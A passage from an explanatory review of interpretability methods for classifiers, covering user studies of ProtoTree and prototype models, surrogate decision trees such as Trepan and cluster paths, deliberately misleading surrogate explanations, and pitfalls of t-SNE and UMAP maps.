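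ProtoPNet is the closest thing in the study to ProtoTree without the hierarchy. People accepted fewer wrong predictions with ProtoPNet, but with 50 people in each group, the nine-point difference could be due to chance. The result gives no evidence that the hierarchy helps people spot wrong predictions, and only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the two models also differ in other ways.

Confusion about trees in general can't explain the poor results. Before the task, participants practised on a small tree that classified fruit and answered 86.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Kim and colleagues also ran a version of the agreement task in which participants marked the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. This is almost exactly the error tracing that Nauta and colleagues had in mind. Participants were right 52.8 per cent of the time, again no better than chance.

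The distinction task provides less evidence about whether people can spot wrong predictions, because its ProtoTree version included only photographs that the model had classified correctly. The GradCAM and BagNet versions also included misclassified photographs, for which participants chose the true class 26.4 and 32.0 per cent of the time, respectively, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

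For ProtoTree, the distinction task measures whether people can follow the model's decisions. Participants had to match the model at two nodes in a row and did so 33.8 per cent of the time. If they were equally good at both, they matched the model about 58 per cent of the time at each node, since 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34. At that rate, someone working through eight nodes alone would reach the model's leaf about once in 80 attempts. This estimate is rough because some nodes are easier than others, but it is far below what we would expect if a person could fully simulate the model, as Nauta and colleagues claim.

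Participants did not notice how little they had understood. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports that in the ProtoTree agreement study, they rated their understanding at 3.7 on average both before and after the task, on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good. The average fell to 3.4 once they learned their scores. Although the explanations had not helped them find mistakes, participants said a model without explanations would have to be 3.8 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it in a low-risk setting, and 5.1 points in a high-risk one.

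### Similar to the network, not to the viewer

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype looked to the part of the photograph ProtoTree had matched it to. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. Yet participants gave higher ratings to the prototypes behind predictions they accepted than to those behind predictions they rejected. They seem to have understood that a match counts as evidence, but to have seen different matches from the network's.

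This gap makes errors harder to trace. A patch that looks wrong to a person may be a good match by the network's measure, and one that looks right may match because of a property the person hasn't noticed. Even when a path is faithful, meaning the network computed every step as displayed, the viewer may have no way to tell which step failed.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE treats prototype models unfairly. They make several objections:

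- People use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently when the thing they are rating is vague.
- The rectangles that mark prototypes can cover much more of the picture than the region that activated the model.
- HIVE hides the similarity values and sorts prototypes by class, although many of these models do not work that way.
- It covers only two prototype models and one dataset for them.

The hidden values are a serious concern for ProtoTree because its original explanations show the similarity at each node, and a viewer could tell from a value near 0.5 that the model had almost taken the other branch. Kim and colleagues removed these values to avoid influencing the similarity ratings. This made sense for measuring human similarity judgements, but it took away a clue that a real user would have when looking for errors.

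Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype classifiers on three datasets, covering birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the most active region and the rating scales with simple choices. Annotators, who had to pass a qualification test, accepted 89.56 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes as meaningful parts of the animal or car, second only to TesNet. But they accepted only 34.97 per cent of ProtoTree's matches between a prototype and a new photograph as showing the same thing. The best of the six models reached 42.98 per cent.

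The mismatch therefore still appears without the rating scales and rectangles, so it is one of the better-supported findings about these models. Its exact size is harder to judge because Davoodi and colleagues don't report how often annotators would accept two patches paired at random.

They also give a plausible cause, which is that training rewards a model for separating classes. A photograph therefore only has to lie closer to the right prototype than to the others, and need not look much like any of them. TesNet reached about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven cat and dog classes with one prototype per class, although the matches looked very poor. This suggests a conflict in ProtoTree's design, because using fewer prototypes makes the tree easier to read but gives each prototype more varied photographs to match.

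Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to predict a model's answer from its ten most active prototypes. People succeeded 96.01 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet, but this is a weaker reply to HIVE than it looks. Each prototype came with a class number and a confidence value, so participants could often answer by finding the class number that appeared most often near the top, without comparing any pictures. The test also left out photographs on which the model needed more than ten prototypes, and it did not measure whether people notice the model's mistakes.

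ProtoTree was not part of that experiment. Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE's tests adequate for ProtoTree because those tests keep the tree structure, and they add that HIVE found the structure interpretable. That reading is generous, since participants understood the fruit tree but did no better than chance with the bird tree.

### Missing a mistake with the formula in view

The patch mismatch would not matter if a person could read every step of the model. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, some participants saw the complete formula of such a model. They were generally worse than those who did not see it at correcting the model's inflated price for an oddly laid-out apartment. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance. They also changed the procedure between experiments, which helps to show when seeing the formula does harm. The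 table's last column converts their test statistics into standard deviations.

| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | How much less people corrected the error when they saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices; participants first guessed the model's output | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices at typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before meeting the model | No detectable difference |
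| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's output; half saw a warning about odd apartments | 0.37 without the warning, no detectable difference with it |

These effects are small to moderate. One possible cause is anchoring, in which a number people already have in mind biases their estimates. In the first two experiments, people who could read the formula were better at guessing the model's inflated price, and they had that guess in front of them when they then estimated the price themselves. But the harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing, so anchoring can't fully explain it. Distraction by the formula's details probably contributes too.

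Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test trees, but their third experiment suggests that asking for the user's own answer before showing the model's is an easy precaution for any such display. People reported more confidence in the simple, visible model in the first experiment but not in the second, so even the effect on stated trust is uncertain.

### What explanations add on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people making classification decisions. People given an AI prediction with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people given no help. Adding an explanation to the prediction improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.09 would put the average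 person with an explanation ahead of about 54 per cent of people who saw only the prediction.

That gain may be an overestimate, because it was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The analysis had no separate category for trees. The closest category to ProtoTree's patches is probably explanation by example, which had an estimated gain of 0.07 and a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so the effect could be anything from modest harm to a useful benefit.

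Haag measured accuracy, which can stay the same while over-reliance grows. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found roughly this pattern with explanations written by a language model. People followed the AI more often when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied chains of written reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

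Newer prototype methods have not solved the problem for images either. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to trained networks. In its user study, participants correctly judged only 44.7 per cent of the wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4 per cent on the bird dataset, although they did well on the correct ones.

Showing a model's steps can also lead people to reject correct predictions. Concept bottleneck models first detect features with human names, such as wing colour, and then predict the class from those features. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of bird photographs in which errors in the detected features appeared to make people reject correct predictions. Letting users correct the features may reduce this. ProtoTree's odd-looking matches could have a similar effect. Its correct predictions had the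 lowest acceptance rate in HIVE, but the margin was too small to be conclusive.

### Explanations of the whole model

Most of these experiments used explanations of single predictions, whereas a class tree is a global explanation of the model. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared the two kinds by reanalysing decisions that 242 people had made about loans and job applicants. Some had seen how much each detail of the case contributed to the prediction, and others had seen rules or summaries of the model's behaviour.

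When the AI was right, the case-by-case explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.46, or from about a 49 to a 59 per cent chance when the AI's confidence was low. The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect, with the odds differing by a factor of 2.83 between low and high confidence. The comparison between local and global explanations is imperfect because the loan study used anchors, a type of rule that also explains a single prediction.

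When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, the case-by-case explanation seemed to reduce copying of the wrong answer among people who reported less enjoyment of effortful thinking, and to increase it among the others. This result rests on only 133 decisions (p = 0.041), and the copying rates that Cau and Spano report, between 11 and 28 per cent, are far below those that their regression for the hiring task implies. The direction of the effect is worth testing again, but its size is not reliable.

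The best evidence for global explanations comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which reports two experiments with professionals. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices. In the other, 200 finance and insurance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. About half, chosen at random, first studied three examples and plots of how each input affected the AI's predictions overall.

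People who had seen the plots judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often and made better choices about which cases to delegate. This happened mainly when the plots showed that the AI weighed the evidence differently from the participant. Seeing this difference reduced overconfidence. A class tree might help in the same way if an unexpected branch made experts question their own habits. But participants saw the AI's predictions only after the experiment, so they had no chance to spot wrong ones.

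## Simplified trees and cluster rules that stand in for a network

ProtoTree and neural-backed decision trees compute their answers with the tree they display, so a researcher has to account for the tree during training. For a network already in use, a researcher can instead train a separate tree to copy its answers. This tree is a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that reproduces most of a complex model's outputs. Its branches usually separate inputs rather than classes. One node might divide loan applicants by income and the next by credit history, until each applicant reaches a leaf marked "approve" or "refuse".

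This approach works for almost any network because it needs only the network's answers. But a tree built from answers alone can predict the network's decisions well without reliably showing why the network makes them.

### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik published Trepan, an early method of this kind, in 1996. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) describe how Trepan works and extend it in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. The original method has four steps.

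1. Run the network on the training examples and label each one with the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.
2. Find the test on the inputs that best separates the network's answers, and use it to split the examples into groups.
3. Before splitting a group again, generate artificial examples that meet all the conditions for belonging to it, and label these with the network too.
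4. Continue with whichever group offers the most room for improvement, until nearly every group has a single answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

Each split in an ordinary decision tree leaves fewer examples in each branch, so the lower splits rest on little data. Trepan avoids this problem by creating as many artificial examples as it needs, since the network can label any input.

The best test is usually the one with the highest information gain, which is the drop in entropy after the split. Entropy measures how mixed a group is. With two possible answers, it is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when all the answers are the same. Suppose a network approves four of eight loan applications, so the entropy is 1. Splitting by credit history gives a group of five with four approvals (entropy 0.72) and a group of three with none (entropy 0). The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 5/8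 × 0.72 = 0.45, so the gain is 0.55. Splitting by gender gives two groups of four, one with three approvals and the other with one. Both have an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19, and Trepan would split by credit history.

Researchers judge the finished tree by its fidelity, the share of examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a tree with perfect fidelity repeats the network's mistakes, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

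Copying a network can have practical advantages over growing a tree directly from the data. Confalonieri and colleagues compared the two methods on a loan dataset and a heart disease dataset. The trees grown directly with C4.5, a standard algorithm, were slightly less accurate than Trepan's and 1.6 to 2 times as complex.

### Making the tree easier to read

Confalonieri and colleagues call their extension Trepan Reloaded. It uses an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a subject and how they are related. In their loan ontology, for example, "male" and "female" fall under "gender", which falls under "quality". The researchers expected people to find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones, so they multiply each feature's information gain by a weight that favours general concepts:

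weight = log(number of concepts at or below the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

If an ontology has 13 concepts and four of them are at or below "gender", the weight of gender is log 4/log 13, or 0.54. In the example above, the gain from splitting by gender falls from 0.19 to 0.10. A feature missing from the ontology gets a weight of zero. If the ontology has no concept for credit history, the gain from splitting by credit history falls from 0.55 to zero, and gender becomes the first split.

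In the study, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree could not use either, and the small loan tree split on gender first. Yet the ontology hardly reduced fidelity.

| | Loans | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 85.98% | 94.65% |
| Trepan's accuracy | 82.43% | 86.02% |
| Trepan Reloaded's accuracy | 80.87% | 82.80% |
| Trepan's fidelity | 92.75% | 89.25% |
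| Trepan Reloaded's fidelity | 92.64% | 88.17% |

Confalonieri and colleagues consider this a small sacrifice for a more readable tree. But in the loan result, trees allowed to use credit history and trees barred from using it agree with the network almost equally often, so fidelity cannot show whether the network uses credit history.

The researchers tested readability with 63 volunteers recruited from students, friends and acquaintances. Twenty-eight had a doctorate, and 47 already knew something about decision trees. In the first two tasks, each volunteer worked with six trees from one of the two subjects, in three sizes and with or without the ontology. They first classified a case, then judged whether a given feature could affect the outcome. In another task, they looked for an action that would change an unfavourable outcome.

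| Task | Correct with Trepan | Correct with Trepan Reloaded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s, down to 24 s |
| Judge whether a feature matters | 78% | 90% | 28 s, down to 21 s |
| Find an action that changes the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s, down to 58 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. In the first two tasks, the volunteers also felt more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. These results are good evidence that the trees are easier to read.

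This is not evidence that the volunteers understood the networks better, because every question was about the tree. For example, they had to judge whether a woman's level of education could affect the decision. If the tree leaves out education, the correct answer is no, even if the network relies heavily on education. The same problem matters more to users in the third task, because a rejected applicant could follow the tree's advice perfectly and the network could still refuse the loan.

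On the heart disease data, the tree from Trepan Reloaded disagreed with the network on about 12 per cent of patients and was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the network. There are only two possible answers, so one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. The network must therefore have been right in nearly every disagreement, and a doctor who used the tree as a guide to the network would have underestimated the network.

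### Describing an image by its clusters

A tree like Trepan's needs inputs that people can name, such as income or cholesterol, but a single pixel means little. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) avoids this problem by building its surrogate from a network's representations.

1. They run training images through the network and record the representations at a few chosen layers.
2. At each layer, they sort the representations into a fixed number of clusters, each with a centre.
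3. For a new image, they find the nearest centre at each layer and list the cluster numbers in order. An image in cluster 2, then 5, then 1 has the path 2→5→1.
4. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the network's answer from the path alone.

Their faithfulness score is the share of images on which the forest and the network agree, the same measure as Trepan's fidelity. They tested it on a network that sorts celebrity photographs into five groups (bald, or with black, blond, brown or grey hair).

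| Layers in the path | Clusters in the final layer | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5 | 71% |
| Earlier layers only | 1 (no information) | 78% |
| All chosen layers | 5 | 81% |
| All chosen layers | 10 | 88% |
| All chosen layers | 15 | about 90% |

The score stopped improving beyond 15 clusters. The final layer produces the class scores, so its clusters are a rough copy of the answer. Most of the rise from 81 to 90 per cent therefore comes from recording the answer in more detail. The 78 per cent is more informative because it shows how much the earlier layers reveal about the answer when the path does not contain it.

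More clusters also mean more paths. The number of possible paths is the product of the numbers of clusters in each layer, so four layers of five clusters allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. Raising the last layer to 15 clusters triples this to 1,875, and adding a fifth layer of five clusters multiplies that by five. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 in the last, which allows 800,000 paths. Only 28,712 of them occurred. The 1,000 most common covered 47 per cent of the images, so a person who studied all 1,000 would still not have seen the paths taken by the other 53 per cent.

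Even the 90 per cent score on the smaller network measures only how much information the path retains, not how much of it a person can use to predict the answer. The forest turns the path into an answer, while the viewer sees a path such as 4→0→0→2 and perhaps some photographs that share it.

The best evidence for cluster paths comes from a network that Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained to make a known mistake. They added a red patch to most cat photographs and a blue patch to most dog photographs. The network was 96.5 per cent accurate on similarly patched images but only 54 per cent accurate when the patch colours were random, so it relied on the patches. One path revealed this reliance. Of its 4,578 images, 4,576 had blue patches and 4,526 showed dogs, so at least 50 cats with blue patches had followed the same path as the dogs. That would be hard to explain if the network were sorting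 the images by animal. A developer who did not know about the patches could have discovered the problem by looking at these images.

The other findings are less secure. In the hair-colour network, one path for grey hair consisted of men in formal suits, and the researchers conclude that clothing and hair shade very likely guided the network's decision. But a cluster can contain many suits just because grey-haired men in the dataset often wear them. The researchers could test this by changing the clothes in the photographs and seeing whether the network's answer changes, as Fröhlich and colleagues did with maple and oak leaves. Kroeger and Bindschaedler themselves describe cluster paths as statistical correlations, not causal guarantees.

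Paths can also change when the network's answers don't. After the researchers shifted photographs by up to 5 per cent and rescaled them by up to 10 per cent, the network's accuracy was still 92 per cent, but only 78 per cent of the cluster assignments matched those for the originals. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network's representations are drifting. It could equally mean that many images lie near the border between two clusters, where a tiny change moves them from one to the other without affecting the answer.

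### Two rules that give the same answers

Trepan and cluster paths both rely on matching outputs, but this is not enough. Suppose a network refuses every applicant who rents a home, and a surrogate refuses every applicant who earns less than 30,000 a year.

| Applicant | Home | Income | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Rents | 22,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben | Rents | 27,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
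| Carla | Owns | 41,000 | Approve | Approve |
| Dev | Owns | 58,000 | Approve | Approve |
| Eva (new) | Owns | 24,000 | Approve | Refuse |
| Finn (new) | Rents | 45,000 | Refuse | Approve |

The surrogate has perfect fidelity on the first four applicants but fails on both new ones. It is already misleading for Ben. According to the surrogate, he needs to earn another 3,000, but the network will refuse him for as long as he rents.

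Collecting more data will not reveal the difference if everyone who rents also has a low income. Trepan's artificial examples might, because the researcher can create a renter with a high income and run the network on that case. But if high-income renters are rare or don't exist, part of a small tree will describe how the network treats cases it will rarely or never be given.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". If a simple surrogate matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin argues that people can then trust neither the explanations nor the model.

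A much simpler copy of a network will almost always be imperfect, but that does not always make it untrustworthy. If a tree failed only for self-employed applicants and everyone knew this, people could still rely on it for all the others. A 10 per cent failure rate is much more damaging when nobody knows which cases it includes.

Rudin also argues that a surrogate may reproduce a system's predictions almost perfectly without showing the reasons for them. The example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce the predictions of a system that uses only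 age and criminal history. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, only that the surrogate can't show whether it depends on race. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin proposes instead using a model that people can read in the first place. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. On the heart disease data, however, the network was about 95 per cent accurate and none of the trees reached 87 per cent. A hospital might want to keep the network for that reason, but one small dataset doesn't refute Rudin, who argues that careful preparation of the data usually closes such gaps.

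### Building a misleading explanation on purpose

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. The model's task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime, using records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of the 37 recorded features such a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often approved of previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the approved features. It consisted of nested if-then rules, with narrower conditions inside broader ones, and was readable enough for some participants to see the real model and judge it directly.

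They also built three surrogates in the same nested form and controlled which features each could use. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the real model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
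| Surrogate with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the approved features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Every participant judged the same model, so the difference in trust came from what they had seen. With only about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between 9.1 and 88 per cent is too wide to be plausibly due to chance. The participants' written reasons also centred on whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently did not help much.

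Fidelity offers little protection here. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading surrogate can have perfect fidelity when two features always vary together, much as renting and low income do in the example above. They also prove a more general result. Suppose a user accepts any explanation that disagrees with the model on at most 5 per cent of cases, and the following are true:

- The best explanation, free to use any feature, disagrees with the model on 1 per cent of cases.
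- The best model without race or gender disagrees with the original model on 1 per cent.
- Restricting an explanation of that second model to acceptable features adds 1 per cent more disagreement.

An explanation that leaves out race and gender then disagrees with the original model on at most 1 + (2 × 1) + 1 = 4 per cent of cases, so the user will accept it. These conditions are likely to hold when other features, such as postcode, carry much of the same information as race.

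The study does not show how often ordinary surrogates mislead people, because the researchers set out to deceive. But a surrogate can also leave out an important feature unintentionally. Trepan Reloaded excludes any feature missing from its ontology, much as Lakkaraju and Bastani excluded race. Its loan trees could not have shown that the network used credit history.

### How a false model can still explain

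Defenders of surrogates can point out that false assumptions are often useful in science. The ideal gas law explains how pressure, volume and temperature are related, even though it falsely treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, uses the law to argue that imperfect fidelity is not in itself a fault. Scientists call a deliberate distortion like this an idealisation. On one influential account, a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. Interactions between particles hardly affect the result at low pressure and high temperature, but they do at high pressure, where physicists know to use a different law.

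Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and they later removed the assumption. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch one distorted a factor that mattered to the question people were using it to answer.

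This is a better standard than Rudin's because it depends on which errors a surrogate makes, not whether it makes any. The misleading bail rules fail it because they distort the role of race, which is what the participants wanted to know about. But the standard is hard to meet. Sullivan applies it to two popular ways of explaining single predictions, ranking features by importance and looking for small changes that would reverse the answer, and finds that both often fail.

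Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares surrogate trees to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and highly idealised, and concludes that the trees fit neither of the two main kinds of idealisation. Scientists use the first kind only until they can do without it, but a surrogate tree with all its simplifications removed would just be the original network. The second kind keeps only the true causes, and there is no guarantee that a surrogate tree does this, because many trees with different features may match the network equally well. A small change in the training data can also change a split near the top of a tree and everything below it.

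Páez nevertheless defends simple surrogates as practical tools. On this view, people understand a model when they can use it successfully and work out what it would do if things were different. A surrogate helps if it approximates the model reasonably well and user studies show that people can interpret it. One of Páez's examples is a tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from a model of diabetes risk. According to Páez, a patient can see from the tree that lowering their cholesterol and using less tobacco would significantly affect the model's classification, and can act on this.

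A surrogate can meet both requirements and still not provide the understanding they are meant to ensure. The misleading bail rules agreed with the model 98.2 per cent of the time, and people could evidently read them. But a participant who relied on them would wrongly conclude that changing a defendant's race could not change the model's answer. The diabetes example depends on the same kind of inference, because the patient needs to know what the model would do if their tobacco use changed. A tree that matches the model on existing patients may be wrong about that.

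### Where the published trees fail

The ideal gas law is safe to use partly because physicists know when it breaks down. Trepan Reloaded, by Confalonieri and colleagues, reports an overall fidelity for each dataset, so readers can see how often the tree fails to match the network but not for whom. In an invented example, a tree sends 800 of 1,000 applicants to one leaf, where it matches the network 99 per cent of the time, and 200 to another, where it matches 67 per cent of the time. The overall fidelity is 92.6 per cent, about the same as in the loan study, but at the second leaf the tree is wrong about the network about one time in three. Printing each leaf's fidelity beside it would be easy and would warn the applicants there.

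Kroeger and Bindschaedler come closer to meeting this condition. They explain that two images near the border of a cluster can share a path despite subtle differences, and advise users to check the paths against other methods. But a path contains only cluster numbers, so a viewer cannot tell whether a particular image lies near a border. Adding the distance to the nearest cluster centre would help.

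A variant of the method also flags an image as unlike the training data if its path is rare. When the researchers set it to accept 95 per cent of normal images, it wrongly accepted 6 or 7 per cent of unusual ones on average. These flags are a useful warning that the network may be unreliable, but they don't identify the ordinary images on which the surrogate and the network disagree.

Better reporting of disagreements would still not reveal the problem with the bail rules, which mislead even when their answers match the model's. Readers would also need to know how the model's answer changes when a feature changes. Researchers could test this by changing one feature at a time, running the network again, and reporting how often the tree predicts the new answer. In the loan example, if they changed Ben's income to 35,000 while he still rented, the tree would fail to predict the network's answer.

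Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a version of this with the six law students who had not taken part in the main study. These students could explore several explanations of the bail model, including some that showed how it treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model, about the same share as in the group that had seen its actual rules. Six people are too few to establish that the approach works, and the approach also depends on users asking about the right feature.

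## Two-dimensional maps of a model's clusters

A map projects a network's own representations into two dimensions, whereas a surrogate tree replaces the network with something simpler. Each point on the map stands for one input, one class or one feature (such as those that sparse autoencoders find), and points with similar representations should land close together. Readers can still see a hierarchy in a map, even though it has no branches, because points form clusters and clusters form larger groups.

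### From hundreds of dimensions to two

People can't see points in 768 dimensions, but they can easily read a flat picture. This is because they see nearby things as similar and things in separate areas as distinct, as *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains. Readers of a map therefore tend to conclude that each cluster is a category, that neighbouring clusters are related and that the gaps between clusters also exist in the original space.

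De Bodt and colleagues mapped 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into 768 numbers. They first used principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which they vary most. The first two directions accounted for only 6.6 per cent of the variation, and the map showed no clear clusters. Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, produced many separate clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. These methods try to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby rather than reproduce all the distances.

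### How t-SNE places the points

The method has four steps.

1. For each point i, it converts the distance d to every other point j into a probability that j is a neighbour of i. The probability is exp(−d²/2σ²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the other points. It sets the width σ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity, and 30 is a common default.
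2. It averages the two probabilities for each pair (j as a neighbour of i, and i as a neighbour of j) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives each pair a value p.
3. It places the points on the page and computes a matching value q for each pair, using 1/(1 + d²) with the distance on the page.
4. It moves the points in small steps to reduce the divergence between the two sets of values, which is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all pairs.

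Close neighbours dominate this sum because each term is multiplied by p. For two points in well-separated clusters, p is almost zero whether the clusters are far apart or very far apart, so the true distance hardly affects where the islands end up. De Bodt and colleagues therefore warn that distances between islands do not indicate distances between clusters in the original data. Even when the method works as intended, it is unsafe to infer that neighbouring islands are related.

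UMAP also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. The main difference is that its pull is stronger, which makes the islands tighter.

Gaps between clusters can also mislead. De Bodt and colleagues note that in maps of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a photograph that a network represents as partly dog and partly cat could appear among the dogs, and the gap between the clusters would wrongly suggest that the network's representations of dogs and cats don't overlap.

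### One picture from very different data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE map cannot reliably show how strongly the data are clustered. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is near 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they are barely separated.

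The theorem covers any dataset divided into two or more clusters, each with more than one point, provided that its silhouette score is defined. For any factor between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose silhouette score is the original score multiplied by that factor, and t-SNE can converge to exactly the same maps for both. This is true at every perplexity.

This happens because, in the method's first step, adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the probabilities do not change. In this invented example, a point has three neighbours, σ is 1 and the constant is 100.

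| Neighbour | Original distance | New distance | Probability in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10.05 | 81% |
| B | 2 | 10.20 | 18% |
| C | 3 | 10.44 | 1.5% |

C was three times as far away as A but is now only 4 per cent farther away. If points in the same cluster were originally 1 apart and points in different clusters were 3 apart, the silhouette score would fall from 0.67 to 0.04, but the map would not change.

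Bergam and colleagues showed that a t-SNE map can make slight differences look like wide gaps. From data on gene activity in 2,638 cells, they built an "impostor" dataset in which all the cells were almost equally far apart, yet its map was very hard to tell from the map of the real data. The impostor kept the order of each cell's neighbours, so the groups in its map had some basis in the data. Dendrograms of the two datasets also had matching branches, but their merge heights showed how weak the impostor's clusters were.

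An exact impostor of n points needs n − 1 dimensions. A layer with 768 outputs could not generate one for 485,900 paragraphs, but it could for the average representations of 100 classes. The exact rule also fails if researchers first compress the data with PCA, as many do. Even then, datasets with very different silhouette scores produced similar maps in tests.

Nearly identical data can also produce different maps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent, and got strikingly different pictures from both t-SNE and UMAP. This matters especially for maps of classes, because neural collapse pushes a network's class averages towards equal distances from one another. When the collapse is strong, tiny remaining differences could determine which classes appear together on the map.

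Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also be useful. Random noise in many dimensions adds roughly such a constant, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE may help by filtering out the noise. A map may therefore be a reasonable way to find weak groups in noisy data, though it can't show that they are weak.

These maps can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that a t-SNE map of a large dataset cannot separate an outlier, however extreme, from the other points by much more than three times their overall width. In practice the gap is usually far smaller. t-SNE often draws outliers at the edge of a cluster, and UMAP tends to put them inside one. A class that the network represents as unlike any other could therefore look like an ordinary member of a group.

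### Clusters that the map hides

A map can also fail to show clusters that exist. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five examples, from 58,000 space shuttle records to 11 million simulated particle collisions. When they sorted each dataset's table of similarities by cluster, clear blocks appeared along the diagonal, but the t-SNE maps showed no major clusters. Three maps looked like a diamond made of many small pieces, one like a ball and one like a hairball.

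On the three smallest datasets, the researchers tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two better algorithms for moving the points. The new algorithms usually reduced the divergence further, but the clusters still didn't appear. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed them clearly, even though its maps had a higher divergence than the t-SNE maps. So t-SNE seems to miss the clusters because of the quantity it minimises, rather than because it minimises that quantity poorly.

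Earlier mathematical work proved that t-SNE reveals well-separated clusters, but one of the proofs requires the clusters to be roughly round, with wide gaps between them. Yang and colleagues checked seven datasets, and none met that proof's conditions. They judged the maps by eye, so their evidence is less exact than a theorem, but the failures they show are clear. A t-SNE map without separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that a network has no categories.

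### The elephant in the data

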